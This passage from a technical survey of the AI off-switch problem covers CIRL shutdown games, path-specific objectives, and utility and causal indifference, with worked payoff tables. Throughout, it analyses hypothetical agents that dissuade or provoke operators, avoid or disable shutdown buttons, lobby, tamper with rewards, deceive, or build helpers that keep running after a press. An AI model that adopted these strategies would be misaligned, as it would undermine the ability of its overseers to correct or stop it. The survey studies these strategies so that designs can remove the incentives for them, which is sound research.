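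Later papers describe the trade-off between uncertainty and error more exactly. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, assume that the agent's belief about V is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and that the human errs more often when less is at stake. The agent then waits if and only if |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, where β measures how erratic the human is. With σ = 2 and β = 1, it waits when μ is between −2 and 2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study an agent that learns from a fallible human's choices between options. They also find that the agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

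In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human benefited most when the agent's uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't simply make the agent as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty reduced that benefit more when the agent had more actions to choose from. The researchers also point out that in their game the agent can learn about the objective only from a press of the switch. With another source available, an agent might disable the switch, learn about the objective from that source and then decide for itself.

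Even in the favourable case, the agent has a control incentive on the button. If the agent waited but the button behaved as though the agent had acted at once, nobody would press it, and the agent's expected utility would fall from 7 to 4. The agent leaves the switch alone because it gains from the human's use of it. The theorem compares waiting with two alternatives, neither of which is persuading the human to press or not to press.

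### When the agent's model of the objective is wrong

The theorem also assumes that the agent considers the right set of possible preferences and assigns them the right probabilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer gets this wrong. In the basic game, the human has one of two sets of preferences with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 to the human under one and −50 under the other, and a safe action is worth 1 under both. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the agent's code turns the −50 into +54.

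The faulty agent prefers the risky action under either set of preferences, so nothing it could learn from the human would change its choice. In 5% of cases, this agent meets a human for whom the action is worth −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the human's expected utility, and the other cases can't make up for this because no outcome is worth more than 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores the instruction to shut down.

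Carey then hard-codes the agent to obey at D2. The human can now ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent starts on the risky one. This is worth 1 with a working agent and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the agent can avoid the situation in which the button works, the faulty agent does so at D1, and the expected loss is again 2.5.

Giving the agent a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this problem either, because an agent that works correctly then shuts down too, and the human gets nothing. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where other safeguards have failed, so it should depend on one small, verified module rather than on an error-free prior and reward function. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or avoid that module.

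### When the agent knows things the human does not

An agent with a correct model can also have reason to bypass a rational human. The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs for running the code are:

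| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. The expected payoff is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is modern.

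Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer at no loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. When the assistant has some private information, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the whole number, the best joint policy has the assistant run one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send the human a limited message can also reduce deference, but if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, some optimal policy has it always defer.

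The human may have reason to object when an agent bypasses the switch, even though doing so raises the human's own payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about. This seems right for an off switch, which people want partly because the stated objective may be wrong.

The presence of other agents can also undermine deference. Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems respond to cyberattacks. Each system would wait for human approval if the other were switched off. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 6. But if one acts at once, the other gets 3 by acting too and only 2 by waiting, so both acting without approval is also an equilibrium.

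### Distorting an instruction and decoding it

In these games the agent can bypass the human or withhold information, but it can't change what the human asks for. Carey and Everitt consider a CIRL agent that can influence the human's request. They prove that such an agent shuts down whenever the human would need it to, provided it learns the human's preferences with certainty, fully controls whether it shuts down, knows what the human has observed, and faces a human who never requests an unnecessary shutdown. One of their counterexamples shows that an agent can fail badly if it infers preferences from a mistaken model of the human.

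The operator wants the agent to stop, tidy or cook, with equal probability. The human's utility is 0 if the agent stops, 1 if it does the task the operator wants, and −1 if it does a task the operator doesn't want. The operator reports what they want, and the report is accurate unless the agent interferes at D1. Interfering shifts the report along the cycle stop → tidy → cook → stop, by one step in one model of the operator and by two steps in the other. It also adds a bonus b to the human's utility if the agent then does a task.

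An agent that is sure the shift is one step can interfere, collect the bonus, and recover the operator's wishes by moving each report back one step:

| Operator wants | Report if the shift is one step | Agent's response | Report if the shift is two steps | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | tidy | stop | cook | tidy |
| tidy | cook | tidy | stop | cook |
| cook | stop | cook | tidy | stop |

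If the agent interferes and its model is right, it always does what the operator wants, and its expected utility is 2(1 + b)/3, which is more than the 2/3 it would get by leaving the operator alone and following the report. If the other model is right, it never does what the operator wants, and its expected utility is −2(1 − b)/3. For a bonus of 0.1, the two values are 0.73 and −0.6, so an agent that is more than 95% confident in its model expects to gain by interfering.

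Carey and Everitt give the outcomes as more than 2/3 if the agent's model is right and −2/3 if the other is true. The second figure corresponds to a bonus close to zero. (Their formula sets the bonus at 1, which would make the outcomes 4/3 and 0.)

The agent's behaviour at D2 always depends on the report, but the agent cooks when the operator says "stop". It does so even when its model is right, because it interprets "stop" as a distorted request for cooking. When its model is wrong, an operator who wants it to stop gives a distorted report that doesn't make it stop. An agent that leaves the operator alone and follows the report gets 2/3 under both models, because it doesn't need to know how interference would have changed the report.

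## Path-specific objectives: leaving the route through the button out of the score

An agent that obeys its button and can influence the operator may be able to raise its utility by affecting whether the operator presses the button. A *path-specific objective* excludes this effect from the agent's score, so the agent can still influence the button but gains nothing by doing so. *Path-specific objectives for safer agent incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, explains how to compute such a score, using a definition by Pearl.

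### Effects along chosen paths

In the aspirin example, Pearl separates the part of a drug's effect that runs through aspirin from the rest. The *path-specific effect* generalizes this to any chosen set of arrows in a causal graph. It compares a new value x of the cause with a reference value x*. Each variable keeps its usual equation, but inputs along the chosen arrows take their new values, while all other inputs take the values they would have had under x*. The path-specific effect is the resulting outcome minus the outcome under x*.

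Pearl calls this path switching, as opposed to fixing variables. Suppose the chain of interest is X → Z → W → Y, but X also affects W directly and Z also affects Y directly. Path switching isolates the chain by giving W the new Z and the old X, and giving Y the new W and the old Z. Z therefore has two values at once, the new one for W and the old one for Y. Holding Z or W constant instead would block the chain.

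In the running example with s = 2, let *leave* be the reference action and *dissuade* the new one, for an operator with ε = 3. The agent's utility is 2 if it leaves this operator alone and 9 if it dissuades them, so the total effect is +7. If the analyst chooses every arrow except D1 → B, the operator still presses the button, the agent stops, and dissuading lowers its utility from 2 to 1. The effect along those arrows is therefore −1. The effect through the button alone is +8, from 2 to 10.

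Here the two parts add up to the total, but they don't always. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If this patient gets the drug while aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, the drug does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment works. A score that omits one path therefore also omits any benefit that needs both paths.

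### Which variables to leave out

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for *delicate* state, their term for parts of the environment that are both *subtle* and *manipulable*. A variable is subtle if a reward for it is hard to specify, and manipulable if deliberately acting on it can easily do harm.

They give several reasons why a variable might be subtle. Its values may have no defensible ranking, as with people's political views, or designers may not trust themselves to write the ranking down. The agent may be able to disable whatever would enforce a penalty. The law may forbid the reward, since deliberately moving a market price can count as market manipulation. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when a judge applies the law and leaves its political consequences to others.

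The separation of roles is the best fit for an off switch. A press is supposed to express the operator's judgement, and rewarding the agent for presses or for their absence gives it a reason to interfere with that judgement. The agent can also manipulate the button by talking the operator into or out of pressing it. Deleting the button from the reward function doesn't solve the problem, because an obedient agent's utility still depends on the button through D2 and S.

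### Computing the score

The procedure has five steps, shown here for the agent's first decision in the running example:

1. Mark the delicate variable, which is the button B.
2. Fix the policy that the agent expects to follow later. Here it obeys at D2, so D1 is the only open decision.
3. Choose a *default action*, written ā. Here it is *leave*.
4. Work out what the delicate variable would have done under the default action. The operator would press the button whenever ε is at most 5.
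5. Run the model with each available action, but impose the button's default behaviour from step 4. The score is the resulting utility.

With the later policy fixed, the score of an action $a$ is the expected value of $U_{a,B_{\bar a}}$. This path-specific objective changes the action while keeping the button's behaviour fixed at $B_{\bar a}$. A control incentive instead concerns the effect of changing the button while the agent's action stays the same. Everitt and colleagues point out that this corresponds to Pearl's indirect effect through the button.

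| D1 | Actual chance of a press | Ordinary expected utility | Chance of a press in the score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| dissuade | 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| provoke | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The agent now leaves the operator alone. All three actions get the same 6 from stopping or carrying on, so their scores differ only by the points subtracted for interfering. This holds for any value s assigned to stopping after a press, because the common part becomes 0.5s + 5 and interfering still subtracts 1 or 0.5. The designer therefore doesn't have to balance s against the value of the task. But if dissuasion subtracted nothing, it would tie with leaving the operator alone, and the agent could choose either.

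The agent still obeys the button after the change. The button is already up or down when the agent reaches D2, so the agent's choice there can't affect it. The agent sees the real button, and after a press it still gets 2 for stopping and 0 for carrying on.

In step 5, the agent's simulated later decision must also respond to the imposed button. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows why with a related example. An agent in a small grid of squares starts with a faulty reward function that rewards gathering rocks, although its designers want diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the fault. An agent that evaluates the future by its present reward function, but foresees that its later actions will follow the corrected one, avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though its later actions would also follow the present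 function has no reason to avoid the user. It passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

The same gap could occur with an off switch. If a designer froze the button only where it enters the payoffs, and the simulated agent at D2 still responded to the real button, the score would still include the path D1 → B → D2 → S → U.

### The modified model and the real world

Farquhar and colleagues prove their result for *Markov decision processes*, a standard model of sequential decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They divide the state into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, which is everything else. Either part may influence the other at the next step, and the reward may depend on both.

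From the current decision onwards, the modified graph G′ omits the arrows to the delicate state from both the agent's actions and the robust state. Removing only the arrows from the actions would still let the agent affect the button through the robust state. For instance, it could let the quality of its work slip and leave the operator to react.

Their Proposition 1 has two parts. The graph G′ admits no control incentive on Z, and the path-specific objective equals

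$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon)$$

up to an additive constant, where π is the policy fixed for later decisions and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course that the delicate state would have taken under the default action.

The first part follows from the soundness of the graphical criterion, since G′ contains no directed path from the action to Z. The second follows from Pearl's definition. Every equation that takes Z as an input now takes $Z_{\bar a}$, and the path-specific effect is the resulting utility minus the utility under the default action. The subtracted term is the same for every action, so dropping it doesn't change how the actions rank. In the running example, the subtracted term has an expected value of 6, and the three scores before adding it back are 0, −1 and −0.5.

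The proposition is about the modified model. In the real world, the arrow D1 → B remains, dissuasion would still work, and the ordinary utility still depends on the button. Farquhar and colleagues argue that G′ is still the right graph for judging this agent's incentives, because a control incentive is defined in terms of optimal policies, and an agent that maximises the path-specific objective is optimal in the modified model, not the original one.

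A single diagram with two buttons also shows this. D1 has an arrow to the real button, which has no path to the agent's score. A second, hypothetical button behaves as it would under the default action, so it has a path to the score but no arrow from D1. Neither button lies on a path from D1 to the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses this kind of diagram, called a twin network, for reward functions.

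### Choosing the default

Any default action removes the incentive, but a poor one can make the agent plan badly. Suppose the agent has a fourth option at D1, saving its work. Saving raises the payoff for stopping after a press from 2 to 6, carries a fixed penalty of 1, and has no effect on the operator. Since the operator presses half the time, saving has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 7, compared with 6 for leaving the operator alone. But saving gets the higher path-specific score only if the imposed chance of a press is above 0.25.

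Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default course. A *policy baseline* simulates what would happen under a trusted policy. A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the delicate state tends to evolve, without simulating any policy. A *fixed state* assumes that it stays as it is now. The table applies them to the button, and supposes for the state baseline that past records show operators pressing 20% of the time:

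| Method | Imposed chance of a press | Score for leaving | Score for saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline (leave the operator alone) | 0.5 | 6 | 7 |
| State baseline (past records) | 0.2 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Fixed state (unpressed) | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Under all three, dissuading scores 1 less than leaving and provoking scores 0.5 less, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Only the policy baseline leads it to save its work. Farquhar and colleagues consider this baseline the most principled, but it requires a simulation good enough to predict what the trusted policy would have led to. They recommend a fixed state only where designers expect little change. For an off switch, using a fixed state means planning as though nobody will ever press the button.

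Whichever method the designer uses, the imposed value must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action. Suppose the designer predicts presses from the operator's facial expression after D1. Dissuasion calms the operator, the prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the score for dissuading rises to 8.2. The incentive has returned because a new path runs from D1 through the expression and the prediction to the score.

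The imposed value should also not depend on the policy that the agent is currently learning, because the standard proofs that learning converges would no longer apply. An earlier proposal shows what can happen otherwise. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea of Chris Olah's in which the agent's own distribution over actions acts as the default. In Taylor's example an agent has four options:

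| Action | Does a press follow? | Utility with the button unpressed | Utility with the button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | no | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | no | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and with the button held unpressed it would score more by making 10 paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button, and with the button held pressed it would score more by shutting down. The only solution is to do each half the time, for a score of 5. The agent's actual utility is always 0, because the button is pressed if it makes paperclips and not if it shuts down. A default that doesn't change as the agent learns avoids this circularity.

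A comment on Taylor's post points out another weakness in the formula. Suppose a coin toss determines whether somebody will press the button, and the agent sees the coin before it acts. Taylor's formula draws the button's value without reference to the coin, so the agent ignores evidence that a press is coming. The policy baseline in Farquhar and colleagues' method starts from the current state, which would include the coin. An agent using this method can therefore save its work when it notices that the operator is worried, but it has no reason to calm the operator down.

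### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method in a simple simulated environment with three actions. The agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. If it takes the long path, it arrives too late to earn more than a small reward. The short path is fast, but a person is standing on it beside a river, and the agent can barge them into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

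| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person falls in the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path. To judge the result, the researchers also calculated each agent's return with a penalty of 11 for barging, which was not part of any agent's objective. A designer could add that penalty in this example, but the method is for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

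The path-specific agent's score is calculated from a fixed state in which the person is still on the path, whatever the agent does. Under this score, barging doesn't open the short path, so the agent takes the long one.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Score in the modified model | Reward with the hidden penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | barges, then short path | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
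| Path-specific | long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | adapts to accidents | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The low reward of 1 is intended, since the reward function omits something the designers care about. The example depends on how the agent breaks a tie. Under the listed payoffs, barging and then taking the long path also scores 1, because barging carries no penalty. Any small penalty for delay would break the tie in favour of going straight to the long path.

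The third agent sometimes barges by accident. When it next chooses an action, the person is already in the river, so the fixed state is now "in the river", the short path is worth 10, and the agent takes it. The objective removes credit only for changes that the current action would cause, so the agent can still respond to the state it finds. If it kept to the long path after such accidents, it would average only about 0.5 with the hidden penalty, compared with 0.9.

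Using a path-specific score differs from instructing an agent to keep the delicate state as it is. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, likewise distinguish having no incentive to change human preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because people's preferences should be able to change in response to good arguments. An agent with an incentive to keep its operator from changing their mind might hide bad news from them, and the path-specific score gives it no such incentive. But the score also gives the agent no reason to repair an off switch that it has broken by accident, if the designer has marked the switch's condition as delicate. That reason would have to come from another part of the design. The method also doesn't prevent harmful side effects on the button, so its safety depends on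 a further condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability.

### Earlier proposals as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier methods amount to imposing a default course on some delicate variable. Two of them use a fixed state as the default. In the first, Everitt and colleagues redesigned a recommender to earn utility from clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. In the second, the agent evaluates future states by its present reward function, as in the rocks and diamonds example.

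Others use a policy baseline. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that optimises the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a safe policy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in the envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody turned the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in it.

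Their experiment has an agent that learns its goal by asking a parent. If the answer is "banker", collecting money gives a reward of 10, and if it is "doctor", collecting a stethoscope gives a reward of 1. Each step subtracts 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoids asking and collects the money, which scores 4.9 under its own undecided goal but −0.1 under the correct one. The counterfactual agent, whose default policy is to ask the mother, works out what she would have said and collects the stethoscope, scoring 0.9. The ordinary agent behaves like one that avoids its operator so as not to receive a shutdown request.

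According to Farquhar and colleagues, both policy-baseline proposals assume that the delicate state doesn't directly influence the rest of the world. That assumption may be reasonable for a reward function stored inside an agent, but it fails for an off switch, because pressing the switch is meant to stop the agent and so changes everything the agent would have done afterwards. The more general framework allows for that influence.

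*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a second sample from the agent's own policy as the baseline. At each step the agent draws two actions independently, performs one, and asks a supervisor to rate the other. If the performed action tampers with the ratings, the inflated rating goes to an unrelated action, so training doesn't favour tampering. The proof assumes that tampering shifts the ratings of all actions by the same amount. In experiments in a 3D environment, the standard algorithms learned to tamper and the decoupled ones did not.

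Krueger and colleagues rotate a group of learners through separate copies of an environment, so that a learner that changes its users moves to another copy before it can benefit. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a restricted policy baseline. Each learner eventually returns to the copies it has influenced, so the method weakens the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it.

A later method, *MONA* (2025), removes the path without imposing a default course. Its agent optimises only the reward for its current step and an overseer's approval of that step. By the same graphical criterion, the agent has a control incentive on the state its action immediately produces, but none on later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control incentives on all of them.

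Leaving a path out of the score also removes the agent's reason to use that path well. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, trained agents on path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, the agent is strong 90% of the time and either defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The ordinary agent always defends, which deceives the opponent when the agent is weak. When the path through the opponent's decision is left out of the score, the agent learns to defend when strong and retreat when weak.

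In the second game, the agent can earn utility only by influencing the other player's decision, usually by informing them accurately but occasionally by misleading them. The path-specific agent learned nothing in this game. Sahbane and colleagues also tested a *shield*, which checks each new policy for deception before the agent adopts it, and the shielded agent reached the best honest policy in both games. The games are tiny, with a single time step and a fixed opponent, but the path-specific agent's failure follows directly from its objective, which leaves out utility gained through the other player's decision. A path-specific agent with an off switch would gain nothing by warning its operator that a press would prevent an accident, because the benefit of the warning would come through the button.

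## Utility indifference and causal indifference

A path-specific score replaces the button's response to the agent's action with its response to a default action. Two related proposals also address the link from D1 to the button. *Utility indifference* gives the agent a compensating reward after a press, so that it gains nothing by changing the probability of a press. *Causal indifference* scores the agent in hypothetical worlds where an intervention sets the button, so the agent's influence on the button doesn't count. Carey and Everitt write both as short algorithms and describe causal indifference as a special case of a path-specific objective.

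### Paying for a press

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) illustrates compensation, the older idea, with a person who has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against humanity. A capable AI would first take control of the detonator or the person. If the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so, and a plan that ignores the detonator is simpler.

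Armstrong's method takes an event with two outcomes and groups the possible worlds by their history up to that event. Within each group, it adds a constant to the utility of every world with one of the outcomes, so that both outcomes have the same expected utility. In the running example, stopping after a press has utility 2 and continuing without a press has utility 10, so the constant is 8. With it added, leaving the operator alone has expected utility 10, dissuading them 9 and provoking them 9.5, and these differ only by the utility the agent loses by interfering.

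The compensation has to be accurate. If the designer sets the payoff for stopping at 12 when carrying on is worth only 10, provoking the operator has a higher expected payoff (11.3) than leaving them alone (11).

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) found the same sensitivity in a simulated car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production. After the press, the reward is −2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric one. In any step, the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the press to 1.5, the agent still lobbied for delay. At 2 it didn't lobby, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

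Since the value of carrying on changes as the agent works, Soares and colleagues have the agent calculate the compensation from its own expectations. Let $R^N$ be the reward for the task and $R^S$ the reward for shutting down properly. The compensation for a first action $d_1$ is

$$f(d_1) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid B=0;\, d_1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid B=1;\, d_1].$$

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, so it gains nothing by preventing one. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so it also gains nothing by causing a press.

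Carey and Everitt's Algorithm 1, written here with Soares and colleagues' reward for the case of a press, has three steps:

1. For each policy $\pi_1$ for D1, find the policy for D2 that maximises $\mathbb{E}[(1-B)R^N + B R^S]$.
2. Assuming that the agent will follow that policy at D2, calculate the compensation $f(\pi_1)$.
3. Return the pair of policies that maximises $\mathbb{E}[(1-B)R^N + B(R^S + f(\pi_1))]$.

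The agent's first move fixes the compensation, which then adds the same amount to every option at D2 and leaves their order unchanged. An agent that sees a press therefore acts as though $R^S$ were its only reward. The definition is not circular, even though the compensation depends on what the agent will do after a press, because the compensation does not affect that choice.

### Planning as if no press will come

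The agent expects a total of $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid B=0;\, d_1]$ whether it receives $R^S$ plus the compensation after a press or $R^N$ without one. The probability of a press therefore doesn't affect its expected utility, and it ranks its first moves by how well they serve the task if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it chooses D1 exactly like an agent that cares only about the task and is certain that nobody will press the button.

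For example, suppose the agent has two more options. It can save its work, as before, which raises the payoff for stopping from 2 to 6 but carries a penalty of 1. It can also build a helper program that ignores the button. The helper raises the value of carrying on from 10 to 11, but it keeps running after a press, which $R^S$ scores at −50.

| D1 | Reward without a press | Reward after a press | Compensation | Score |
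|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| dissuade | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| provoke | 9.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| save work | 9 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| build the helper | 11 | −50 | 61 | 11 |

The agent builds the helper. A press would then have terrible results under $R^S$, but the compensation increases to offset them. The agent also has no reason to save its work, because it loses in compensation whatever it gains after a press.

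Soares and colleagues prove in general that if one action is better for the task than another by any amount, the agent prefers it, however much harm it does to a later shutdown. In their example, an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery halt when someone presses the button. In one of Holtman's simulations, a compensated agent gave up a step of production to improve its petrol assembly line just before a press that it could predict exactly, and it never used the improvement.

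One point in favour of utility indifference is that designers do want the agent to concentrate on its task until someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with wanting the agent to maintain its ability to shut down, and ask how much effort it should spend on maintaining that ability. Unlimited effort is a poor answer, because the agent might use up valuable resources on endless checks.

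A designer can put a limited concern for shutdown into the task reward itself. Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 in any state from which an agent pursuing $R^S$ could expect to earn less than 5. The penalty depends on the state of the factory, not on when the switch is pressed, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. In one test, electric car production would fail at step 10 unless the agent gave up one car at step 3 to protect it. The agent gave up the car only when the penalty was in place. The penalty also led the agent to build a second assembly line that it could stop instead of an equally expensive one that it couldn't.

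The penalty covers only what $R^S$ measures. Holtman's $R^S$ counts finished cars, so it would miss a subagent that went on making petrol engines. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer subagents they can stop and redirect, because their own plans may change. That seems plausible, but Holtman doesn't prove it.

### Managing the news

Another flaw in the compensation formula is that it conditions on nobody pressing the button. The agent can infer other facts from this, just as someone who sees that a sprinkler is off can infer that it is raining.

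Soares and colleagues describe an agent that earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected reward is 5. It can also build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected reward given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, valuing it as though it made heads certain. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that people would press the button for it.

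When Holtman simulated a similar gamble, the agent with Soares and colleagues' compensation accepted it even with a 30% chance of winning, while an ordinary agent refused at 60% and accepted at 70%. The formula also fails when the agent is certain that a press is coming, because the expected reward given no press is then undefined. Holtman's simulator treated undefined values as zero, and the agent resumed lobbying. Armstrong had foreseen the problem and recommended applying the method to an event that stays uncertain, such as a quantum measurement.

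Fixing the weights of the press and no-press cases doesn't help if the agent still conditions on the button. *Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent that gives the no-press case a weight of 75% whatever the real chance of a press. In its example, an asteroid is 99% likely to hit Earth, and the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The no-press case then includes only worlds where the asteroid misses, so 75% of the agent's score comes from worlds in which Earth survives.

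Soares and colleagues suggest counterfactual reasoning as a possible repair. If an intervention holds the button unpressed, the coin is still fair and the asteroid is still on its way, so watching the coin is worth 5 with or without the arm.

### Scoring the agent under both settings of the button

Causal indifference uses interventions in this way. Carey and Everitt's Algorithm 2 returns the policy that maximises

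$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid do(B=0)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid do(B=1)].$$

Causal indifference evaluates the policy once with the button held unpressed and once with it held pressed. This intervention cuts the arrow from the agent's decision D1 to the button B, so the agent can't change how much either case counts, and no compensation is necessary.

In the running example, averaging the two cases gives the same scores as the path-specific objective with a policy baseline, including 6 for leaving the operator alone and 7 for saving work. Building the helper scores −19.5. The agent therefore saves its work and doesn't build the helper. A bad result after a press now lowers the agent's score, and no compensation offsets the loss.

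Equal weights can make the agent prepare too much. If operators press the button only 1% of the time, saving work gains the agent 0.04 on average but loses it 1, and the agent still saves. The designer can address this by choosing weights that match a forecast of presses, provided that the agent's choices don't affect the forecast.

Carey and Everitt prove what each algorithm needs in order to produce an agent that obeys the button, keeps the human vigilant and can be shut down without harm. They set $R^S$ to 0 if the agent shuts down and to $-k$ if it doesn't. Proposition 16, on utility indifference, makes four assumptions:

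1. Any policy whose first move is best for the task given no press keeps the human vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever it is needed.
2. After any such first move, the agent is still able to obey the presses that occur.
3. Under every policy, a press and no press both have a positive probability.
4. Under every policy, shutting the agent down leaves the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

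For some k, the agent then meets the three requirements, except that the proposition guarantees obedience only to presses that actually occur.

Proposition 17, on causal indifference, needs two assumptions. For every sufficiently large k, all optimal policies must keep the human vigilant and allow shutdown without harm, and at least one policy must be obedient. The result is also stronger, because even in situations where nobody would press the button, the agent would obey if someone did.

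The helper program shows why the assumption about obedience matters. Building it is best for the task, but the agent can't shut down completely afterwards, so Proposition 16 doesn't apply. Proposition 17 requires only that some policy be obedient, and the agent has one, which is to leave the operator alone and then stop when asked.

Its proof makes k large. Suppose the expected task reward always lies between −10 and 10, and every disobedient policy fails to shut down after at least 1% of presses. (Some such minimum exists because the model has finitely many policies.) A disobedient policy then scores at most 10 − 0.01k, while an obedient one scores at least −10. If k is above 2,000, every obedient policy scores higher than every disobedient one.

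Both propositions assume vigilance, which no choice of k ensures. Carey and Everitt call this a bridging assumption and give an example where it fails and the agent manipulates the human under both methods. The propositions are still useful because they isolate the question of whether the plans that suit the agent's objective also leave the operator able to judge when to press, which designers can investigate.

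### Taylor's die

Causal indifference scores the agent under interventions that don't normally happen. Taylor proposed making them happen very rarely, using a three-sided die that the agent can't see. On one rare roll, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down. On another, equally rare, a mechanism presses it automatically. On every other roll the button works normally. The agent's utility is

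$$U = q\,[\text{held up}]\,R^N + (1-q)\,[\text{held down}]\,R^S,$$

where each bracket is 1 if that roll occurs and 0 otherwise, and q is a constant between 0 and 1. On ordinary rolls the agent gets nothing whatever it does.

Physical force on the button makes no difference in the worlds that count, so the agent has no reason to press or guard it, but it does have a reason to watch it. If the button goes down, the only roll that matters and fits the evidence is the one that forces it down, so the agent pursues $R^S$. Before then, it gathers resources that would be useful whether or not the button goes down, and puts off decisions that depend on the button. With q close to 1, the agent mostly plans for the case without a press, as under utility indifference.

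Taylor describes two problems with this design. The first is that the agent makes bad bets. In the worlds it optimizes for, the button is unrelated to what people want, so an operator reaching for the button is not evidence that it will be pressed. Suppose that q is one half and somebody offers the agent a ticket that costs 1 and pays 3 if the button stays up. The agent calculates an expected gain of 0.5, so it buys the ticket even while the operator's hand is on the button, although in the real world it almost always loses that bet.

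The second problem is more serious because it brings back the incentive to manipulate people. People who press a button and find that it doesn't work may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs in Taylor's example. Half of the agent's concern is for worlds where the button fails, so it has a reason to ensure that nobody in those worlds wants to stop it.

In the running example, suppose that an operator who wants to press the button but finds it dead pulls the plug instead, leaving the agent with 0 before any loss from interfering:

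| D1 | Button held up | Button held down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| dissuade | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| provoke | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

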